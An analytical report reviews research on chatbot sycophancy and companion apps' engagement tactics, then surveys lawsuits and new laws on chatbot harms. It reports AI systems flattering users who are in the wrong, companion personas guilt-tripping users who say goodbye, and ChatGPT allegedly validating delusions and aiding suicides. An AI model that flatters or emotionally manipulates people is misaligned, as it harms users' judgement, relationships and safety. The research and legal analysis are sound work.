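Sycophancy is less common in ordinary use than in tests, because tests concentrate on situations that invite flattery. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic then changed its training, and the rate for relationship advice halved between two versions of its Opus model. Results also depend on how researchers reach a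 model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the chat apps people use with the developer interfaces used in many tests.

### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

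These results bear on both links, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between them therefore combines the effect of praise with the effect of condemnation. The team also measured people's intentions just after the chat and did not check whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

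### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, a language model playing the user chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, while others hinted at a secret or ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this.

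The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an experimental companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it replied that it had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger accounted for the extra messages, rather than enjoyment. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

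This is strong evidence that a chatbot's words can delay someone's departure, but the delay was little more than a minute. A further experiment suggests that the tactic can also backfire, because it made people more inclined to give up the app. The audit also cannot establish that the companies asked for these replies. Language models learn from fiction, which is full of tearful goodbyes, and on three of the apps the researchers were talking to popular characters, whose personas are often written by users on apps of this kind.

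### Whether advertising changes the incentive

A feed's owner earns more when people see more advertisements. De Freitas and colleagues correctly argue that subscriptions and in-app purchases also reward companion apps for keeping people engaged, but the incentives differ. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who sends twice as many messages uses more computing and pays nothing extra. The provider mainly needs that person to renew, so it benefits more from their attachment than from the time they spend. On the ChatGPT plans that carry advertisements, each further exchange also gives OpenAI another chance to show one.

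The audit of goodbyes allows a rough comparison of apps with and without advertising. The three apps that carried advertisements at the time had manipulation rates of 59%, 57% and 13.5%, while Replika and Character.ai, which carried none, had rates of 31% and 26.5%. The average is higher for the apps with advertising, but one of them also had the lowest rate of the five. Flourish showed no manipulation, which could be because it sold no premium extras or because its makers designed it for mental health. Training a model on ratings can also make it sycophantic, even if the developer has no plan to make money from longer use.

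### Trials that lasted several weeks

In the best-known trial, Fang and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

In a month-long study, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The regression coefficients were small, ranging from 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale to 0.10 for dependence on a five-point scale. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the required minimum, so these figures don't show that longer use caused the differences.

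The randomised comparisons are less alarming. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users, but at equal usage they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. However, the voice itself affected usage, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort a comparison. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that participants received $100 for finishing, so the trial gives little evidence about who would have continued unpaid.

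In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an open model's persona to be more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that includes simulating emotion and showing an interest in the user. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

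At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet warmth raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by about as much. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern that is found in addictions and that people often complain about in feeds. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference.

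About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That share means little by itself, because random changes in people's answers would also put many of them in this group. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern.

Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional health, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations. This is good evidence against a large average effect within a month, but it does not rule out serious harm to a few people. If the warmer versions had lowered the emotional health of 2% of users by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 standard deviations.

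In the newest trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of sycophancy by assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Including a neutral chatbot avoided the main weakness of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one lowered people's satisfaction with their real social interactions from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how much time they spent with others, and their mood was no worse. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

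These effects are small, and the researchers were more likely to find them because they picked situations in which uncritical support could do harm. Both they and Kirk's team also fixed how often people talked to the AI, which makes the comparisons cleaner but means neither trial can show whether flattery or warmth makes people use an assistant for longer.

### Reduced loneliness and who chooses a companion

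Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard. In another study, students assigned a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than those without one. Daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly first.

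The benefits are evidence against the idea that companionship from a machine is harmful in itself. Users could still become dependent, since relief gives them a reason to return. A chatbot could make someone less lonely in the short term and still replace a friend over a year, but six weeks is too short to find out whether that happens.

The longest study here, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. These users chose to use a chatbot, so selection effects could explain part of the result.

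Heavy chatbot users can be lonelier than other people even if chatbots do no harm, because lonely people may be more likely to become heavy users. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone in a group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom are lonely. If half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others become heavy users, 56% of heavy users will be lonely, compared with 12% of everyone else. Surveying the same people twice helps because researchers can account for how each person started. But a divorce between the two surveys could make someone unhappier and also increase their chatbot use.

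A second problem is that only 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users completed the later survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction, which depends on assumptions about why the others dropped out.

A trial can also miss harm because of who takes part. Only 8% of the people in Kirk's trial had been using AI for companionship or emotional support every week, and those most at risk may be the ones who seek out an AI companion and talk to it for hours. A trial that assigns short daily chats to the general public provides little evidence about them.

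### Which parts of the feed mechanism carry over

Of the criticisms made of feeds, the one about training targets applies best to assistants. Both can learn from immediate reactions, which are a poor guide to what people will value later. Kirk's results suggest that developers could avoid this by testing a new persona beyond the first conversation. People grew to like the colder versions more over the month, so a company that tested only first conversations would have picked a warmer one.

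Infinite scroll and autoplay have no close equivalent in assistants, which stop after each reply and wait for the user to write something. An offer of further help makes it easier to continue, but the user still has to respond. Notifications would carry over to any companion app that messages the user first, though these studies did not test them. Private chat also doesn't show users other people's holidays and job promotions. Ibrahim and colleagues found a different comparison, between the chatbot and people's friends and family. Satisfaction fell as the chatbot came close to making people feel as well understood as their friends and family did.

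Assistants can do two things that social media feeds cannot. An assistant can tell a user that his conduct was right after hearing only his side, and a persona can plead with him not to leave. A feed can show him posts that flatter his opinions, but it cannot respond to his account of an argument he had.

Time spent is a worse measure of harm for assistants than for feeds. A daily limit of one hour would not have prevented the change that Cheng and colleagues found after eight rounds of conversation. It would be more direct to measure how often a model sides with users who are in the wrong, or how it responds when users say goodbye. Outsiders can do both with test accounts.

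There is now fairly good evidence that an assistant's design can increase users' attachment and their wish to return, but only weak evidence that this leaves the average user worse off, and hardly any experimental evidence that it harms vulnerable heavy users. Testing whether design increases attachment and whether that in turn causes harm would require a trial that randomly assigned the assistant's design, let people use it as much as they liked, included a group with no assistant and followed everyone for a year or more. It would also need safeguards for participants who became distressed, and probably a provider's cooperation.

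## Product-liability claims over addictive or harmful design

A person who sues over an assistant's design has to show only that it probably caused one particular injury, not that it harms people on average. Dozens of families and individual users have brought such claims against chatbot companies in American courts. Most of these claims rely on a theory that lawyers developed for lawsuits against social media companies.

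### Suing over design instead of posts

A manufacturer can be liable if a product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous, or if the manufacturer fails to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A negligence claim requires carelessness, but it can apply even if the harm did not come from a product.

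Suppose a girl develops an eating disorder after watching dieting videos until three every morning. If her parents sue the platform for showing her the videos, Section 230 probably bars the claim, because other people made the videos. They have a better chance if they sue over the autoplay and late-night notifications that kept her awake, because the company built those features. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let parents bring a similar claim against Snap over a filter that displayed users' speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast.

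Judges disagree about how far this reasoning goes. In 2023 the judge overseeing the federal social media cases held that Section 230 barred design-defect claims over endless feeds and engagement algorithms, but not over weak parental controls. California's state courts have been more receptive to such claims. In November 2025 a judge there again rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and sent three test cases to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). The highest court in Massachusetts reached a similar result in April 2026, letting the state sue over Instagram because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from users' posts (Law360, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026).

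### The verdict in K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first of the Californian test cases ended on 25 March 2026. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. She testified that she became depressed, developed body dysmorphia and withdrew from friends and family. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

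The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her illness. They did not have to find that social media was the only cause, or even the main one. The companies pointed to evidence of abuse at home and to her therapy records, in which the therapist never mentioned social media as a cause. Her lawyers relied heavily on internal documents, including a Meta memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps.

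Before the jury decided K.G.M.'s case, the court ruled that the social media platforms were not "products" for product liability purposes, but it allowed negligence claims to go ahead. K.G.M. therefore won without the product label, and a chatbot claimant might do the same. Michigan Public describes the case as the first time a jury has treated social media apps as defective products, which is misleading as an account of the law.

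Meta and Google said they would appeal. The trial was a test case for about 2,000 related lawsuits, but its verdict does not bind the juries in those cases.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling and Meta's settlement

More than 3,000 similar lawsuits are pending in federal court, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). Meta and TikTok wanted the Ninth Circuit to rule on their Section 230 defence before any trial. American defendants normally have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal, but courts make an exception for some immunities from suit, because an appeal after trial comes too late to protect a right not to face trial.

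On 10 August 2026 the court held that this exception did not apply. The court wrote that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw), so the companies had appealed too early. As EPIC points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the court did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about addictive design.

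The digital rights group EFF objects that the three judges ignored *Roommates.com*, in which the full Ninth Circuit said that Section 230 protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The statute's wording gives this objection some support, since it provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The ruling matters most to small companies, which may be unable to afford a trial even if they would win.

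A chatbot provider that loses a Section 230 motion in a federal court in the western states will now usually have to hand over evidence, and perhaps go through a trial, before it can appeal. The ruling does not bind state courts, where most of the ChatGPT cases are. State courts can also follow different rules on when a defendant can appeal. The Massachusetts court, for example, let Meta appeal early before rejecting its defence.

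The first federal trial, in a case state attorneys general brought against Meta, was due to begin on 19 August. Meta had told the court that the states were demanding more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). Meta settled with state attorneys general that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls the settlement a landmark, but the settlement sets no precedent on whether addictive design makes a company liable.

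### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading early ruling on chatbots came in a lawsuit over Character.AI, a companion app. Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became dependent on the app's characters before he killed himself in 2024. She sued the company, its founders and Google for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims.

On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) describes how the company compared its characters to the non-player characters in video games, whose lines the First Amendment protects. Conway was not persuaded that the comparison settled the matter. She also treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself, but not for claims that arose from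 the ideas its characters expressed. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, Google had to stay in the case because Garcia had alleged that it knew of the dangers and gave significant help.

Conway did not rule on whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death, because she was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

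### The ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Daily Journal, they allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions for suicide and offered to draft a note to his parents. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

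Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Four concern deaths, and in the other three, users are suing for harm to themselves. In one of the death cases, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025).

The claimants in those seven cases asked California's courts to coordinate them with the Raines' case. Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared evidence and legal questions, although each case remains separate and could have its own trial. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. A judge granted the request, which by then covered twelve cases, on 3 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) created Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 and paused the cases until a coordinating judge took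 over.

That judge is now Ethan Schulman. In August he approved a team of lead lawyers for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which adds that Microsoft is a defendant too. By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, and the parties still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

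Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Complaints filed for both estates allege that GPT-4o reinforced his delusion that his family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. The case over Adams's death is in state court, while Soelberg's estate sued over his suicide in federal court.

On 13 April 2026, the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the second case or pause it until the state court had dealt with the first. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, partly because a company may know that its product endangers its users without knowing that it endangers other people. The ruling decided only where the claims could proceed, not whether they have merit.

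### Whether an assistant is a product

To use strict liability, the claimants must show that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and this is a serious argument. A user receives no object, OpenAI changes the model frequently, and ChatGPT composes each answer for one person, much as an adviser would. Product liability law also generally does not cover ideas. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit held that readers who fell seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia could not sue its publisher under product liability law, because their complaint was about the information in the book. Character Technologies relied on the same principle in *Garcia*, arguing in a motion quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) that product liability does not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas".

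The mushroom ruling also distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that defective software might be a product too. An assistant has features of both the encyclopedia and the chart. It conveys ideas, but the usual reasons for making manufacturers strictly liable also apply, because OpenAI supplies the same software to millions of people who cannot inspect it, and only OpenAI can correct a dangerous tendency.

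Conway's compromise in *Garcia* is sensible because it exposes the software to product liability without treating every sentence as a product. It works well for a missing age check but is much harder to apply to sycophancy, a software defect that shows up only in the ideas expressed to the user.

Whether a claim is for negligence or strict liability affects what evidence claimants can use, as well as whether they must prove carelessness. In California, they generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but they can use them in a strict liability case. A jury considering strict liability might therefore hear OpenAI's figures on how much one update improved ChatGPT's replies about suicide, as evidence that the company could have made earlier versions safer.

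Legislators can settle whether AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, would apply product liability law to them. The EU has already revised its Product Liability Directive to count software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But the directive's recitals exclude pure information, such as the content of an e-book, so European courts will also have to separate an assistant's design from what it writes. UK law is less clear because its 1987 statute defines a product as goods or electricity, which may or may not include software delivered online.

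### Defects that consist of words

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Soelberg complaint uses this test when it alleges that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI could point to users who found a warm and attentive assistant comforting. The claimants would reply that OpenAI could have kept the assistant warm and still stopped it from agreeing with delusions.

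In the social media cases, lawyers can criticise autoplay without mentioning any video. The ChatGPT claimants have tried the same approach. The petition for coordination lists five features that allegedly created psychological dependence, some much easier than others to separate from the assistant's words.

| Alleged defect | Can it be described without the replies? | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
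| Availability at all hours | Yes | Most websites never close, and users value this |
| Memory of intimate details | Mostly | Users can switch memory off, and one trial found that it made little difference |
| Encouraging further exchanges | Partly | An offer of help is often useful |
| Human-like mannerisms | Partly | Tone is part of expression, as it is in a novel |
| Sycophancy | Hardly | Agreeing with a user expresses an opinion |

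The features easiest to describe as design are not the most plausible causes of serious harm. Constant availability resembles an endless feed, but a court is unlikely to find software defective because it is always available. Sycophancy has much better experimental support as a cause of harm, but it is also the hardest feature for a court to judge without judging what the assistant said.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. A lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers and did not end the conversation when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts.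 The first two allegations are about what ChatGPT wrote, while the third is about a missing safeguard, so it is closer to a conventional design claim.

Claimants could avoid part of this problem by treating sycophancy as a measurable tendency. An expert could run hundreds of test conversations and show that the model validated delusions far more often than a feasible alternative, which would be evidence about the design rather than a single reply. The jury would still need the actual conversation to decide whether the tendency had affected the person who died.

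### Whether the provider owed a duty

A negligence claim requires a duty of care. Companies usually owe their customers reasonable care in designing what they supply, and Judge Conway accepted at the motion-to-dismiss stage that Character Technologies owed such a duty. OpenAI has a stronger argument against a duty when a user attacks someone else, because American law generally does not require anyone to control or report another adult.

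On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss lawsuits over the February shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, in which the attacker killed eight people. It argued that it has no "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to protect identifiable victims of a patient's threats, but a therapist knows a limited number of patients and is trained to assess them. OpenAI has more than a billion users and would have to judge most of them from text alone. It has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, denying that it could have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

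OpenAI has a stronger defence against the claim that it should have called the police than against the claim that ChatGPT made an attack more likely. Similarly, a carmaker must fit working brakes but does not have to report reckless drivers. The Tumbler Ridge claimants accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. They have unusually good evidence of what OpenAI knew, since it had already suspended the attacker's account over violent content. That knowledge does not by itself create a duty to warn, but it makes it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

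### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

Causation is probably the hardest element to prove in the suicide cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant's conduct caused a mental illness that led to the suicide, or when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. Many of the complaints are written to fit these exceptions, alleging that ChatGPT caused or worsened delusions and then failed to respond to clear signs of danger.

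OpenAI can also blame the user's conduct, and it has cited misuse in its defence of the Raine case. Some users lie about their purpose or rephrase a request until the assistant complies, and a jury may reduce damages for this. The defence is weaker if the user was a child or was already delusional, and weaker still if a trivial change of wording was enough to get past a safeguard meant partly for people in distress.

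Claimants suing over AI assistants have a great advantage over social media users because a chat log records what the user disclosed and how the assistant responded. A social media feed may show someone thousands of posts, and it is often impossible to know which of them mattered or how closely she read them. If a user mentions a plan to an assistant at 11:40 and it encourages the plan at 11:41, the claimant has a direct sequence of events that K.G.M. lacked. No third party wrote the assistant's reply, which also removes much of the Section 230 defence.

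The chat log can also help the provider. In its motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accuses the claimants of quoting selectively. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous requests the attacker made. If there were 2,000, ChatGPT would have failed to refuse about 200, and one detailed answer could matter more than all the refusals. Both sides therefore have reason to want the jury to see the whole log. A federal judge has already refused to keep the attacker's conversations entirely sealed.

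Even a complete transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Claimants may turn to population studies to fill the gap, but these would need to show a large effect. Suppose that, over a year, 10 in 100,000 people with a certain history die by suicide, compared with 15 in 100,000 people with the same history who use a chatbot heavily. Even if chatbots caused the whole difference, they would account for only five of those 15 deaths:

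share of deaths caused by use = (15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 33%

Based on the study alone, any one heavy user's death would more likely than not have had another cause. Heavy use accounts for more than half of such deaths among heavy users only when it more than doubles the risk, which is why some American courts look for a doubling. These figures are invented, and no study has established such a rate for chatbots. Claimants will have to combine general research with details of the individual case, such as a sudden change in the user's beliefs soon after a model update. A jury can also find that the chatbot was a substantial factor alongside an earlier illness, as the K.G.M. jury did with social media.

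### Which injuries count

Death and physical injury plainly count as damage, but much of the harm from engagement, such as emotional dependence, involves neither. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against a gambling company because the state's product liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. But K.G.M. recovered damages for depression and anxiety in California, so the outcome can depend on the state and the type of claim.

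Product liability favours the most extreme cases. A family whose son has died can sue for wrongful death, while a man who spent two years confiding in an AI persona and lost touch with his friends may have no claim worth bringing. His claim would be stronger if he had a diagnosed illness or hospital bills, rather than dependence alone.

### The First Amendment defence

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages that a court awards in a private lawsuit. It could therefore defeat some claims even if the claimant proved every element.

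Character Technologies made the free-speech defence most fully in *Garcia*. American courts have repeatedly dismissed lawsuits that blamed songs, films and video games for suicides or violence. If such lawsuits could succeed, an author would have to write with the most vulnerable member of the audience in mind, and an assistant's provider would have the same incentive. If a jury could award millions because ChatGPT discussed the Stoics' view of suicide, OpenAI might stop it from discussing the subject with anyone, including philosophy students and bereaved relatives.

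The First Amendment also protects users' freedom to receive information, and this part of the defence does not depend on whether a chatbot can have free-speech rights of its own. Providers can add that choosing how a model should respond is an editorial decision, like the platforms' decisions about selecting and arranging posts that the Supreme Court treated as protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

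Garcia's lawyers replied that a chatbot's output is not speech, because no human intends to express it. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, which questioned whether the First Amendment protects what an algorithm does without human judgment. Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Semafor reports. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

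In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE rightly criticises this analysis as cursory. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, the ban would plainly restrict what citizens could read, even though no human had written the criticism. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) adds that people now routinely use AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge, so a rule that left AI output unprotected would reach far beyond companion apps.

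But speech can be protected without being immune from every lawsuit, as defamation law shows. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting one. By that distinction, an allegation that ChatGPT helped a particular person plan his death is much stronger than an allegation that it discussed death in gloomy terms. The comparison with songs and novels is also imperfect, because a songwriter doesn't know who is listening, while an assistant may be answering someone who has just described his plans.

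Claimants can also target conduct that has little to do with any message, such as failing to check users' ages or to warn that long use may worsen delusions. Requiring these measures would leave ChatGPT free to express any opinion. Courts have declined to treat the First Amendment as a complete bar to failure-to-warn claims, according to Mondaq. In the Florida State University case, a victim's widow has likewise argued that free speech cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her argument is strong if the claim concerns a missing warning or safeguard. If her case depends on the content of ChatGPT's answers, she will also need to show that the First Amendment does not protect those answers.

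### Claims by states and the Federal Trade Commission

Governments can avoid some of these difficulties by suing over what companies tell the public. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits mainly allege that OpenAI deceptively described ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it knew of serious dangers. The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependence. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

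A state that sues over deception has to identify misleading statements, but it generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. OpenAI can argue that a broad promise to take safety seriously is too vague to be false. Deception claims have worked against social media. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms.

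In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began a study by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Neither step is a finding that a company broke the law, but the FTC can demand internal test results and safety records without first surviving a motion to dismiss.

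## Laws written for chatbots and what they borrow from platform law

The families suing OpenAI have to base their claims on law that predates chatbots. Since 2025, New York, California, Australia and China have adopted rules for conversational AI, mostly to protect children. Some of these rules repeat what already applied to social media, while others cover things a chatbot can do that a social media feed can't, such as telling a child that it misses her.

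### The new laws and their dates

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) followed on 1 January 2026. Both states have since passed stricter laws for under-18s. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on twelve "unsafe" companion features on 28 October 2026, and the ban starts on 1 January 2027 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

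In Australia, companies wrote the Age-Restricted Material Codes, and the online safety regulator registered them after finding their safeguards appropriate, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). The codes that cover companion chatbots have applied since 9 March 2026, and MLex (2026) puts the maximum penalty at A$49.5 million per breach.

China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality in continuing emotional conversations. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The assessment requirement therefore covers many companion apps too small for the DSA's strictest duties.

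### Which chatbots count as companions

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This test depends on what the software can do, not on what its maker sells it for. A general assistant that a widower first used for recipes could therefore meet it if he can also turn to the assistant for company in the evenings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) names ChatGPT and Gemini as assistants that can meet the definition.

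New York's 2025 definition is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It also excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for research, technical help or efficiency. The widower's assistant could well fall outside the definition, particularly if it never asks how he feels.

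The 2026 law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, avoids this problem by covering any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, including homework tutors and coding assistants. The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

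California and New York both exempt customer service bots, but on different terms. California exempts a bot used "only" for customer service. An airline's chatbot would still qualify if a passenger said she was flying to her father's funeral and it replied kindly before changing her seat. New York's 2026 law exempts a bot only if it cannot respond on any topic other than customer service. Few bots built on language models would pass, since a persistent customer can usually get one to do something unrelated, such as write a poem. The airline could still run its bot in New York, but it would have to check passengers' ages or withhold all twelve features from them.

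Australia sorts chatbots by the risk of their content. AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* reports that chatbots advertising sexual conversations must check ages, while lower-risk assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot need only safeguards to stop them from producing sexual content or encouraging self-harm. This spares most users an age check, but it does little about a chatbot that makes a child emotionally dependent without mentioning sex or self-harm.

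### Telling users it is a machine

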